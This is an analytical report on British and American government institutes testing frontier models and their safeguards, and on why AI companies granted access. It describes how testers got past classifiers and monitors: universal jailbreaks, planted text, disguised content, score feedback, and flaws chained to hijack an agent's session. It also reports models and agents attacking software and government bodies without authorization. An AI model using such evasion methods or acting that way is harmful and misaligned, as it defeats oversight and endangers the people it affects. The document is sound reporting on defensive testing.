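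These scores are now out of date. UK AISI later reported that models completed 50% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and that in 2025 it tested the first model to complete an expert-level task.

The tests are more useful as evidence of what the governments had to offer, though much of it wasn't unique to governments. CAISI relied mostly on tests that anyone could download, and AISI had adapted more than half of its software and reasoning tests from METR, a private evaluator that Anthropic had already brought in to examine the June Sonnet. But AISI had also commissioned 32 private hacking tasks from specialists and written questions about criminal activity with advice from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. For o1, experts from the US signals intelligence agency, the National Security Agency, and the US civilian cyber-defense agency read records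 of the model's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were.

Few companies could have arranged that for themselves. But AISI's hacking suite had only two expert-level tasks and none at the level of state hackers, where secret knowledge would probably matter most. The unpublished biology results might show a bigger contribution.

### How much the companies wanted the publicity

OpenAI had the most obvious need for good publicity. In May 2024 it disbanded the team it had set up to keep future AI systems under control. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024). Reporters also found that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that discouraged them from criticizing it.

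On 22 July 2024, Brian Schatz and four other senators sent Sam Altman a letter with a dozen questions and asked for answers by 13 August (US Senate, 2024). The ninth question was whether OpenAI would commit to giving US government agencies its next major model to test before release. In a footnote, the senators cited Politico's report about Britain.

Altman responded publicly on 1 August by announcing that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give CAISI early access to its next model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, he repeated in the same post a promise to use at least 20% of the company's computing power for safety, which Leike had accused OpenAI of breaking. He also said in the post that OpenAI had dropped the clauses that kept former employees quiet. TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government*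 suggested that the announcement might be part of a public relations campaign against critics of OpenAI's safety record.

The post was almost certainly a response to the senators' letter, since it addressed several of their complaints at once. But this doesn't show that OpenAI agreed to the tests because of the letter. Altman wrote that his team had already been working with CAISI, and an agreement of this kind would take more than ten days to negotiate. The criticism probably affected when he announced the agreement and how he presented it, and it may have made OpenAI more eager to finish it.

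OpenAI also faced possible new laws. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) connected the August agreements with a growing push for regulation, including a controversial AI bill in California. In Britain, Labour had won the July election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. Some of OpenAI's critics could vote on its regulation, so its concern about its reputation that summer is nearly impossible to separate from its concern about regulation.

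When OpenAI (2024) launched o1-preview in September, its launch post mentioned its agreements with the two institutes alongside its other safety work. The system card for the full o1 in December said that both institutes had tested the model but that their evaluations were "not included in this report". The institutes published them 13 days after the launch, so customers reading about o1 on launch day could learn that two governments had tested it but not what they had found. The institutes' results for the upgraded Sonnet came four weeks after its launch.

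AISI has tried to stop companies from using its tests as a seal of approval. Ilott and Leung wrote that the tests were not "government safety certificates", and in both joint reports the institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. Irving told TIME this was because the science wasn't strong enough to rule out every risk. But few customers read such disclaimers, and it sounds reassuring that a government has tested a model at all.

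Google's behavior is harder to explain as an attempt to improve its reputation. It gave AISI a model before either of its rivals did, and seems not to have sought credit. The British government announced in its spring Budget that it had tested a frontier model, but did not name it. The public learned that it was Gemini Ultra only when TIME reported it in January 2025, about a year after the test. A company that had agreed mainly to look responsible would have wanted people to know, especially when the test had gone well and the press was criticizing its rivals for not taking part. Google may have wanted the goodwill of British ministers, who did know. Google DeepMind could also work with AISI more easily because they were in the same city.

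Anthropic was somewhere in between. It disclosed the British test of the June Sonnet in two sentences of the model card, which Hersey called a "rare move", but gave none of the results. The disclosure was useful to Anthropic, coming two months after Politico had reported that Claude 3 went untested, but the company could have publicized it much more.

Testing could also embarrass a company. After the Sonnet results came out, *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a piece by the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, used them to argue that the model had "significant shortcomings" in both biology and safeguards. By letting in the testers, Anthropic had given its critics official evidence against it. Government tests still produce embarrassing findings. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software that other programs depend on, without authorization,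 more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

In 2024 that risk was fairly small. The institutes released their results after the launch, too late to spoil it, and they said other models had similar weaknesses, so Anthropic did not look unusually careless. Still, a company that only wanted praise would have done better to hire a private evaluator, which would have been easier to control than an institute free to publish bad news.

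By then, though, refusing access could also embarrass a company. Within three months of Politico's report, the senators cited the shortfall in British access in their criticism of OpenAI. A company that gave access risked a bad finding some weeks after its launch, but one that refused might have to explain to legislators why its rivals had agreed. Once Google and Anthropic had both taken part, avoiding criticism was a stronger reason for OpenAI to agree than winning praise.

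## Safeguard tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2025

In 2024 AISI and CAISI could routinely get past the safeguards on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That mattered less while models could do little to help a would-be terrorist, but by mid-2025 the companies were no longer confident that this was still true. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May with extra protections against misuse. In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and runs software for its user. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but took precautions as if it could.

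Both companies worried most about universal jailbreaks. An ordinary jailbreak may get one harmful answer and then need reworking for the next question, while a universal one works on most questions in a field. In May 2025, Anthropic called universal jailbreaks the most concerning attacks. Making a weapon takes many steps, so anyone who wants a model's help with all of them needs either a universal jailbreak or the time to keep reworking ordinary ones.

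Anthropic's main defense was its Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI systems that read a conversation and block dangerous exchanges. OpenAI used several layers of protection, starting with training the model to refuse dangerous requests. If the model answered anyway, a fast filter checked whether the conversation was about biology. Conversations about biology went to a slower model, the monitor, which judged how dangerous the answer was and could block it. OpenAI also banned users who kept making dangerous requests. Each layer sometimes failed. On difficult prompts from expert testers, the model alone gave a safe response 88% of the time, and on another difficult set the monitor caught 84% of the answers it should have caught. An attacker had to get past both the model and the monitor, which is much harder than getting past one, unless the same trick works on both.

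### What the companies gave the testers

On 12 September 2025 the two companies each published an account of how the British and American institutes had been testing these defenses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave both institutes several early versions of its classifiers, which they tested on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic supplied versions of the models with anything from no safeguards to the full set, so that testers could get an attack working on an undefended model and then adapt it as they added defenses. It also told them how the safeguards worked, which weaknesses it already knew about and exactly which requests its policy prohibited.

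Anthropic also let the testers see the classifiers' scores as they worked. An ordinary user learns only that the system has blocked a message, but a tester who sees the scores can tell whether a small change to the message helped, even if the classifier blocks both versions, and can use that to gradually improve an attack.

OpenAI gave AISI much the same access, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). From May, AISI had prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, and the monitor's written reasons for stopping a message or letting it through. OpenAI switched off some protections so that AISI could test the others separately, and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided "non-public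 tooling and safeguard details".

OpenAI seems to have shown AISI details of its defenses that it didn't show CAISI, its own government's institute. Both institutes had early access to ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, but in the system cards OpenAI reports giving the policy text and the monitor's reasoning to AISI and doesn't mention giving them to CAISI. American pressure doesn't explain this difference, and a wish to win favor in Washington probably doesn't either. The most likely reason is that AISI had a bigger team and was doing a longer project on biology, while CAISI was looking at something else.

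This access was also much more generous than what AISI usually got for measuring a model's abilities, such as its few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that September. Companies can use the results of safeguard tests to fix problems, while ability tests mainly help the government judge how worried to be. More generous access for safeguard tests in 2025 is what one would expect if companies wanted AISI for its expertise.

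### What the institutes found in Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic credits "government red-teamers" as a group, without separating AISI's discoveries from CAISI's. The testers found that certain text planted in a conversation could mislead the early classifiers, and Anthropic patched the weakness. They also found several ways to disguise harmful material so that the classifiers didn't recognize it, and Anthropic used these findings to improve detection.

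Anthropic made a much bigger change in response to one universal jailbreak. It decided that the attack revealed a flaw in the design, so it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks. This is the best evidence in Anthropic's account that the testers were useful, because a company that wanted only to please a government could have just blocked that particular attack.

The testers also built software that improves attacks automatically. It turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, which Anthropic was still using to strengthen its defenses when it published its account. They questioned the company's reasoning too, including how much evidence it needed before relying on its assumptions about attackers. Anthropic's account is good evidence that the testers helped, but it gives little indication of how much. Anthropic gives no number of attacks or success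 rates, and it says that the testers found some weaknesses only after release.

### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI credits CAISI with finding two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI studied an early version to learn how it worked, then found the flaws when it attacked the released product in July. Under some conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonated the user on any website they had logged into.

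At first CAISI thought the flaws were useless, because OpenAI's other protections seemed to stop anyone from exploiting them. It then combined them with an attack on the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. An ordinary security tester might have given up on the flaws, and someone who knew only about jailbreaks might never have looked for them. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

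The repair was quick and valuable, but it came after launch. OpenAI credits only the American institute, CAISI, with finding these two flaws. In *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), CAISI's parent agency, NIST, described the work behind both companies' accounts as a partnership with AISI.

### The biological safeguards before GPT-5

AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards is the best-documented example of a full cycle of testing and repair. The work began in May 2025 with o3, an existing model, and an early version of the new defenses. AISI could start testing the defenses while OpenAI was still working on the product they would protect, so there was less time pressure than in the 2024 tests.

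OpenAI supplied the harmful questions, and AISI looked for methods that would get the system to answer them all. AISI attacked the system by hand and with automated tools, using the policy text and the monitor's reasoning to find weak points. When an attack worked, AISI reported it, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and AISI attacked the new version. The teams met roughly once a week.

After four rounds, the testers had found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. The system card mentions both institutes when describing these tests, but OpenAI's September account credits the biological work to AISI. OpenAI had patched all seven attacks by the launch on 17 July, and it promised to send the updated system back for another test.

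Between May and August, AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed reports on its findings. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering or how it enforced its policy, and others led it to train its classifiers further. OpenAI also began measuring the monitor against a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks. Some of the most useful findings came from testing the whole product. AISI discovered gaps that let harmful material in or out without triggering the monitor, and OpenAI couldn't have closed them just by making the monitor better at recognizing danger.

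The next published test came with GPT-5 in August. OpenAI reused ChatGPT Agent's filter and monitor without repeating its in-house measurements of them, but AISI attacked the system again. It found several ways to make the model answer harmful questions without making the answers worse. The monitor flagged the results, except for one jailbreak that got past every layer. CEPA, an American think tank, wrote in 2026 that AISI had found more than a dozen vulnerabilities before GPT-5's release and that OpenAI had fixed them all by then, but OpenAI wrote in the system card that this jailbreak "is being patched".

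According to OpenAI, the AI Security Institute (AISI) considered its safeguards substantially stronger by the end of the testing. New universal attacks required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, described a similar trend across the industry. It compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some kinds of harmful request, the better defended one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak.

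The exchange kept OpenAI from launching ChatGPT Agent with at least seven general ways around its biological safeguards. It is less clear how much harm this prevented. A criminal would have had to find the same attacks without the policy text or the monitor's reasoning, and OpenAI said some of them would have been much harder to find without AISI's access and skill. OpenAI would also have caught some later through its monitoring or its bug bounty, a program that invites selected researchers to report jailbreaks. But it would then have had to reproduce and fix each one while people were using the product, and might have had to retrain the model.

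OpenAI's repairs also applied to GPT-5, which shared the same monitor. Its engineers spent time on custom versions for AISI and on the regular meetings, but the British government presumably paid the testers.

### Whether someone else could have done it

OpenAI had other people attack GPT-5's biological safeguards too, and it published enough about them for a rough comparison.

| Testers | Effort | What they found |
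|---|---|---|
| 19 people with biology PhDs | About 380 hours over 10 days | 46 possible jailbreaks; three gave practically useful weapons information, which the monitor would have blocked |
| Participants on Gray Swan's online platform | 28,367 attempts | 277 good reports; of 60 examples reviewed, the monitor would have blocked 58, and the other two were grading errors |
| FAR.AI, a private research group | 80 hours in one week | Several partial weaknesses and one possible full bypass, which made the answers much worse |
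| AISI | Ongoing work since May; hours not published | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which got past every layer |

AISI did best, but it also had the most help. It had known these defenses for three months and could read the monitor's reasoning. With the same advantages, FAR.AI might have found the same vulnerability. The results for ChatGPT Agent are hard to compare for the same reason. FAR.AI found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours. Sixteen testers with relevant PhDs submitted 179 conversations, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds on first scoring. AISI found seven universal attacks, but it had four rounds of work and inside information.

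OpenAI was already giving private groups sensitive access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested a helpful-only version of GPT-5. Apollo Research could read some of the model's internal reasoning. METR had three weeks of access, and OpenAI answered its questions about how the model was trained. METR said this access would have come too late for the best response to a serious danger, had it found one, because some of the risks it was studying arise while a company is using a model internally. AISI avoided some of this problem by starting its safeguard tests early, but OpenAI could have let a private group start in May too.

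The testing of GPT-5.6 in 2026 allows a fairer comparison. From 3 June, OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organizations more than a month with the model, and let them see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels. Before launch, OpenAI fixed everything they had reported. It also ran its own automated attacks, which used over 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. With the best universal jailbreak these attacks found, the model at first completed 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

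AISI had similar access and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within a few hours. The jailbreaks let the model complete long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities, apparently with no loss of ability. OpenAI's own staff, despite their enormous computing resources, had therefore missed weaknesses that AISI could find quickly. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that AISI has useful skills. It doesn't show that AISI was better than the four private teams, because OpenAI didn't publish a count of what those teams found.

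AISI's expertise seems to come mainly from the people it hires. CEPA credits AISI's success partly to recruiting from Google DeepMind and other leading labs, which also helped the companies trust it. The New York Times describes Xander Davies, who leads the red team, as a 25-year-old American. The team used its own algorithm to send one chatbot thousands of automated prompts until the chatbot gave a recipe for a lethal mixture. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A private firm could hire similar people, but someone would have to pay for months of work on a single company's safeguards.

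Anthropic already pays for other kinds of outside testing. It wrote in 2025 that bug bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams can find subtler problems. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, SC Media reported that a public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. Testers found no universal jailbreak and only two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks. That is encouraging, but a few good testers with inside knowledge may learn more than a large crowd without it.

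A tester's independence probably matters less for finding flaws than for convincing others that the results are reliable. A company employee with the same skill could find the same flaw, though someone who helped design the safeguards may share the assumptions that led to it. But an employee may not want to delay a colleague's launch, and a private tester may want another contract. AISI has a weaker version of the same problem, since it needs the company to let it test again. OpenAI praised organizations with "both the resources and incentives to rigorously evaluate AI systems", and said outside analysis builds "accountability and trust". That is partly an argument about reputation, but a company that wanted only a reputable name on its system card had no need to show AISI unfinished prototypes.

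### Whether the tests still lead to repairs

The companies do repair their safeguards, but AISI has soon found ways around them again. In April 2026 it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking question OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI afterward had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't check whether the final defenses worked. OpenAI launched the model without that check, though it had results from other outside testers showing that their verified high-severity jailbreaks no longer worked on the launch version.

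With GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks AISI had reported before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Hacking may be harder to police than biology, because a defender looking for a flaw in a company's software asks many of the same questions as an attacker. In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6, its monitoring caught 94.8% of high-risk biological material and 80.6% of high-risk hacking material. The tests used difficult examples, so these rates don't show how often the monitoring fails in normal use, but the gap fits AISI's experience.

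OpenAI evidently values AISI's findings, but it has twice released a model without waiting for AISI to confirm that its patches worked. It was still fixing a full bypass when it released GPT-5, and it released GPT-5.5 without AISI's check of the final system. A delay costs money, and OpenAI could reasonably think that its other defenses, including bans, would limit the harm from one remaining jailbreak. Still, the two releases suggest that OpenAI relied on AISI more to find attacks than to judge whether its fixes worked.

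OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes how the company checked that its new model's safeguards still covered every jailbreak from earlier periods of testing, presumably including those AISI reported. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes that gain to new training methods, so AISI can't take much credit for it. OpenAI had also delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the protections, which shows that it will wait when it considers the danger serious enough.

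### Classified knowledge and the nuclear classifier

Both companies say they value what governments know about national security. Anthropic wrote that governments bring "unique capabilities", particularly in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modeling (working out who might attack and how). OpenAI wrote that working with partner governments lets it "tap into their national security expertise". Neither statement says that anyone shared secrets, and people who have worked in intelligence can use what they learned about how attackers think without revealing anything classified. CEPA says that safety institutes have access to national security information that frontier labs lack, but it gives no example of that information improving a model.

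In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic said a private company would struggle to judge nuclear risks alone because much of the relevant information is sensitive. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) pointed out that misuse is also hard to police, because an AI company can't easily tell a legitimate researcher from someone trying to build a bomb.

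NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment, then used what they had learned to write a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a nuclear weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier without having to see everything the weapons experts knew.

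Checking the classifier was difficult because Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations and NNSA couldn't share its secrets. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds more, some harmful and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the right answers. Anthropic then improved the classifier and repeated the process.

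In these tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Those figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at more than 300. If the scores came from that set, only 80 or 90 prompts were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3 or 4% of harmless conversations could still flag none of them. That error rate could be a problem in practice, since most people who mention nuclear weapons to a chatbot aren't trying to build one.

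Anthropic was already using the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic when it announced the project in August 2025. The classifier produced false alarms, including some from people discussing events in the Middle East. A further step that examined several flagged conversations together identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged harmful test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know the company had switched it on.

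AISI could do something similar. Britain has nuclear weapons too, and its officials could write a list that was safe to share. The institute's ban on entering classified material into a company's systems wouldn't prevent that. But an American company can get nuclear advice from its own government, which doesn't have to clear the information for a foreign firm. Britain and the United States also share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, so the US government may already have access to much of what British agencies know. British secrets would give a company a reason to work with AISI only if they included something useful that the Americans lacked or wouldn't share. Britain may have such information about some hackers or weapons, but no published case shows it.

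In the biological tests, Britain seems to have contributed specialist skill more than secret information. OpenAI supplied the harmful questions itself, and had worked with SecureBio and other outside experts to identify the most important steps in making a weapon. For some of its tests of what the models knew, it had used Gryphon Scientific, a private firm that had worked with dangerous biological agents in a national security setting. AISI's team included people with biosecurity expertise, who may have helped it recognize dangerous answers. But the published fixes addressed jailbreaks, gaps in monitoring and mistakes in enforcing the policy, all of which a skilled tester could have found without classified information.

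AISI described its own contribution in much the same way in September 2025, emphasizing its experts in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to make AI systems fail. It has worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, to adapt the way security researchers report software flaws for reporting flaws in AI safeguards. The two published this useful work for anyone to read, even though GCHQ keeps many secrets.

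Britain may have contributed more than is publicly known. AISI also tested GPT-5's hacking, biological and chemical abilities, where classified knowledge would have been more useful than in the search for jailbreaks, and OpenAI's system card gives no results from those tests. But a government can disclose that it gave such help while keeping the details secret. Anthropic and NNSA announced the nuclear classifier without revealing what was on the list, and AISI would have had good reason to announce a British equivalent.

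## British agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

By the end of 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each let AISI test at least one unreleased model under unpublished terms. Between February 2025 and May 2026, the British government signed agreements with all three and with Microsoft that put part of each relationship in writing. Most are memoranda of understanding, which state what two parties intend to do and usually have no legal force. Three of them cover both safety research and the government's use of the company's products, so they might contain signs that companies traded access for goodwill.

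The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran AISI at the time, signed the first agreement, with Anthropic. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mostly about using AI to help people find government information and services online. One paragraph concerns Anthropic's plan to "continue" its research with AISI on the abilities and risks of AI systems. The two sides also planned to explore work on science, supply chains and start-ups.

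Sam Altman and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) that July. Its terms are vaguer. The two sides agreed to look for uses of OpenAI's models in areas such as justice, defence and education. OpenAI might also take part in AI Growth Zones, places where the government wants companies to build data centers. Its work with AISI "may include" a new program for sharing technical information.

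Of these three broad agreements, only Google's mentions access to models. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company promised AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". It also promised information about economic effects, new security risks and signs that AI progress was speeding up. On the same day, AISI and Google DeepMind announced a second memorandum, which covers only research. Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote for the company in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that it would share proprietary models, data and ideas. The joint projects include monitoring models' written reasoning and studying how chatbots affect people's wellbeing. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* called this research agreement an important part of DSIT's wider deal.

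In May 2026, Microsoft announced agreements with AISI and CAISI together, covering tests of its frontier models and their safeguards. Its agreement with AISI has no commercial part. Neither Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* nor AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* mentions British public services or investment.

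| Agreement | British signatory | Model access and research | Public services and investment | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 13 February 2025 | DSIT | Continued research with AISI; no mention of model access | AI for government information and services; possible work on science, supply chains and start-ups | Voluntary, not binding |
| OpenAI, 21 July 2025 | DSIT | Possible information sharing and safety research with AISI; no mention of model access | AI in public services; possible role in AI Growth Zones | Voluntary, not binding |
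| Google DeepMind, 11 December 2025 | DSIT | "Priority technical access" for AISI; joint research | Possible versions of Gemini for government and schools; priority use of scientific tools for British researchers; no financial commitments | Voluntary, not binding; runs for 36 months |
| Google DeepMind research agreement, 11 December 2025 | AISI | Shared models, data and ideas; joint publications | None | No statement in the announcements |
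| Microsoft, May 2026 | AISI | Tests of models and safeguards; research on testing methods | None | No statement in the announcements |

None of the three DSIT memoranda commits a company to giving access before release. In 2023 the labs had promised "early or priority access", but in 2025 Google promised only "priority" access, the weaker term. AISI's actual access was much better than this wording suggests. By the time Altman signed OpenAI's memorandum in July 2025, AISI had spent about two months attacking unfinished versions of the company's safeguards. OpenAI had mentioned formal agreements with both institutes in 2024, so the working terms are presumably in unpublished documents.

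Google had let AISI test a model nearly two years before its memorandum, OpenAI about ten months before, and Anthropic about eight. The memoranda therefore can't have persuaded the labs to start giving access, though the labs may have hoped that access would lead to some such agreement.

Access doesn't seem to depend on the memoranda either. Andy Burnham's government abolished DSIT in July 2026, and in September ministers admitted that parts of it had still not been assigned to another department (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July, when all three labs were still giving it access to their recent models.

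### Labour's promised law

Labour had promised binding rules during the election campaign. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for laws, the new government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and announced no bill. But in November, Kyle told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate in 2025 to make the labs' voluntary testing promises binding.

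The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had postponed a short bill that would have required companies to hand over large models for AISI to test. They delayed it partly to align with the new Trump administration and partly because they worried it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was talking about a longer bill that would also cover copyright, and in October the government said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems.

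Pressure for a law grew again in 2026, after AI agents made by American labs attacked government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States. In September a British government spokesperson said the government shouldn't assume that existing rules would "always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). But at Labour's autumn conference the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centers to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

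Breese quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, who told the website Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which isn't the same as a ban. Narayan's argument also doesn't help AISI, because an American lab can train a model in the United States and sell it in Britain.

On 19 October the government proposed new powers in an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the aim was to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, and that ministers would work out the details later in consultation with industry. Smith's opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) interpreted the amendment much more broadly. It argued that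 ministers would be able to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and punish them if they refused. For instance, if an energy company used a model, the developer might count as one of its critical suppliers.

Smith may be right, but powers that depend on who supplies an energy company are poorly suited to examining a model before anyone uses it. In November a House of Commons committee still listed the lack of legal powers over model access as one of ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies will report incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

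Burnham responded to the pressure with four principles, one of them independent verification. In *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026), the journalist Shehab Khan said, "Principles are not laws." Then on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). That duty had been the main point of the bill ministers were planning two years earlier.

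### Access as the threat of a law rose and fell

If the labs were giving access to head off a British law, they should have given more in 2024, when Labour was planning one, and less in 2025, when the plan faded. This roughly fits 2024, when AISI tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in the autumn. But Google had already shared Gemini Ultra under Rishi Sunak, who had no plans to legislate. Anthropic launched the June version of Sonnet, which AISI had already tested, about a week after Labour published its manifesto. The company may have expected a Labour government, as almost everyone did, but it can't have been reacting to anything that government had done.

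Events in 2025 go against the theory. AISI got its deepest known access between May and August, while working on OpenAI's biological safeguards, after the bill had been delayed. Google signed its two memoranda in December, two months after the government said existing regulators should do most of the regulating. AISI was also getting better at its job throughout this period, which is a simpler explanation for the deeper access.

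One could defend the theory by treating access as insurance against a law. Ministers hadn't ruled out a law in 2025, so a company that wanted them to be in no hurry to pass one had a reason to keep helping. I find this plausible as a description of how a policy team thinks, but it predicts access whether or not a law is likely, so the record so far can't be evidence against it.

Reynolds's statement may finally make it possible to test the insurance theory. If the labs start giving AISI less time or less information in 2027 and the US government does not object, the theory will look much stronger.

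In its March 2025 submission on the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI suggested that companies working voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. This shows that OpenAI's policy staff saw voluntary cooperation as something they could exchange for lighter rules, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI offered Britain such a trade.

Much less of what the labs told British ministers about the planned bill is public. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it hoped its own safety policy would become a prototype for regulation, so it may have minded a law less than its rivals did. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks was blunter. After Narayan announced incident-reporting plans in October 2026, she praised that focus but warned against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness" (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI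 Security Plans*).

The labs' clearest request was about copyright. In 2025 OpenAI asked the government for a broad exception that would let developers train on copyrighted work. Narayan's remarks at the Labour conference suggest that the government still hadn't granted one. British musicians, writers and publishers had fought the idea hard, and two years of cooperation with AISI evidently didn't outweigh their opposition.

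### The companies' business in Britain

The companies have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Britain. Britain was one of OpenAI's top three markets for paying subscribers and for developers building on its models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI and UK government form partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025). OpenAI also chose Britain for its first office abroad, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and UK Government Partner on AI Infrastructure and Deployment*. Around President Trump's state visit in September 2025, Microsoft pledged $30 billion of investment in Britain over four years and Google pledged £5 billion over two.

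The American and British governments encouraged the companies to think of security and business together. Their technology deal (White House, *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*) lists cooperation between AISI and CAISI alongside exports of chips, data centers and models. Google promised in its own memorandum to support that deal. In its press release on the Google agreement, DSIT claimed that the deal with Washington had helped secure more than £24 billion of private technology investment in a single month, though some of that money would probably have come anyway.

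Still, the size of a company's British business doesn't predict very well how early it gave access. Google, which had the strongest ties to Britain through London-based DeepMind, was the first to share a model, as one would expect. But Anthropic shared a model before OpenAI did, though OpenAI had far more users in 2024. Microsoft has sold software to the British government for decades and made the largest of these investment pledges, yet it was the last to announce an agreement with AISI. It had relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so it may have had fewer of its own to test.

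Microsoft gave a different reason for its agreement. It wrote that testing for national security risks depends on expertise "uniquely held" by the two institutes and the agencies they work with. This could be flattery, but Microsoft's British business is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the company signed with both countries at once and described both in the same terms. It also wrote repeatedly about public trust, which is closer to the argument from reputation.

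The government has given work to at least one of the labs. DSIT chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, starting with help for jobseekers. Anthropic said the project built on the 2025 memorandum. Under that memorandum, signing was not supposed to affect later purchasing decisions. Google's agreement has a stronger clause, under which taking part would "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in any competition. Such clauses help protect the government from complaints by rival suppliers, but they can't remove the head start a company gets from working with officials before a project begins.

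Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggested that regulators may be more inclined to favor OpenAI in policy decisions if it can make them dependent on its tools. According to DESIblitz (2025), critics called an earlier agreement between Britain and Google "dangerously naive" because they thought politicians would find it harder to regulate companies that public services relied on.

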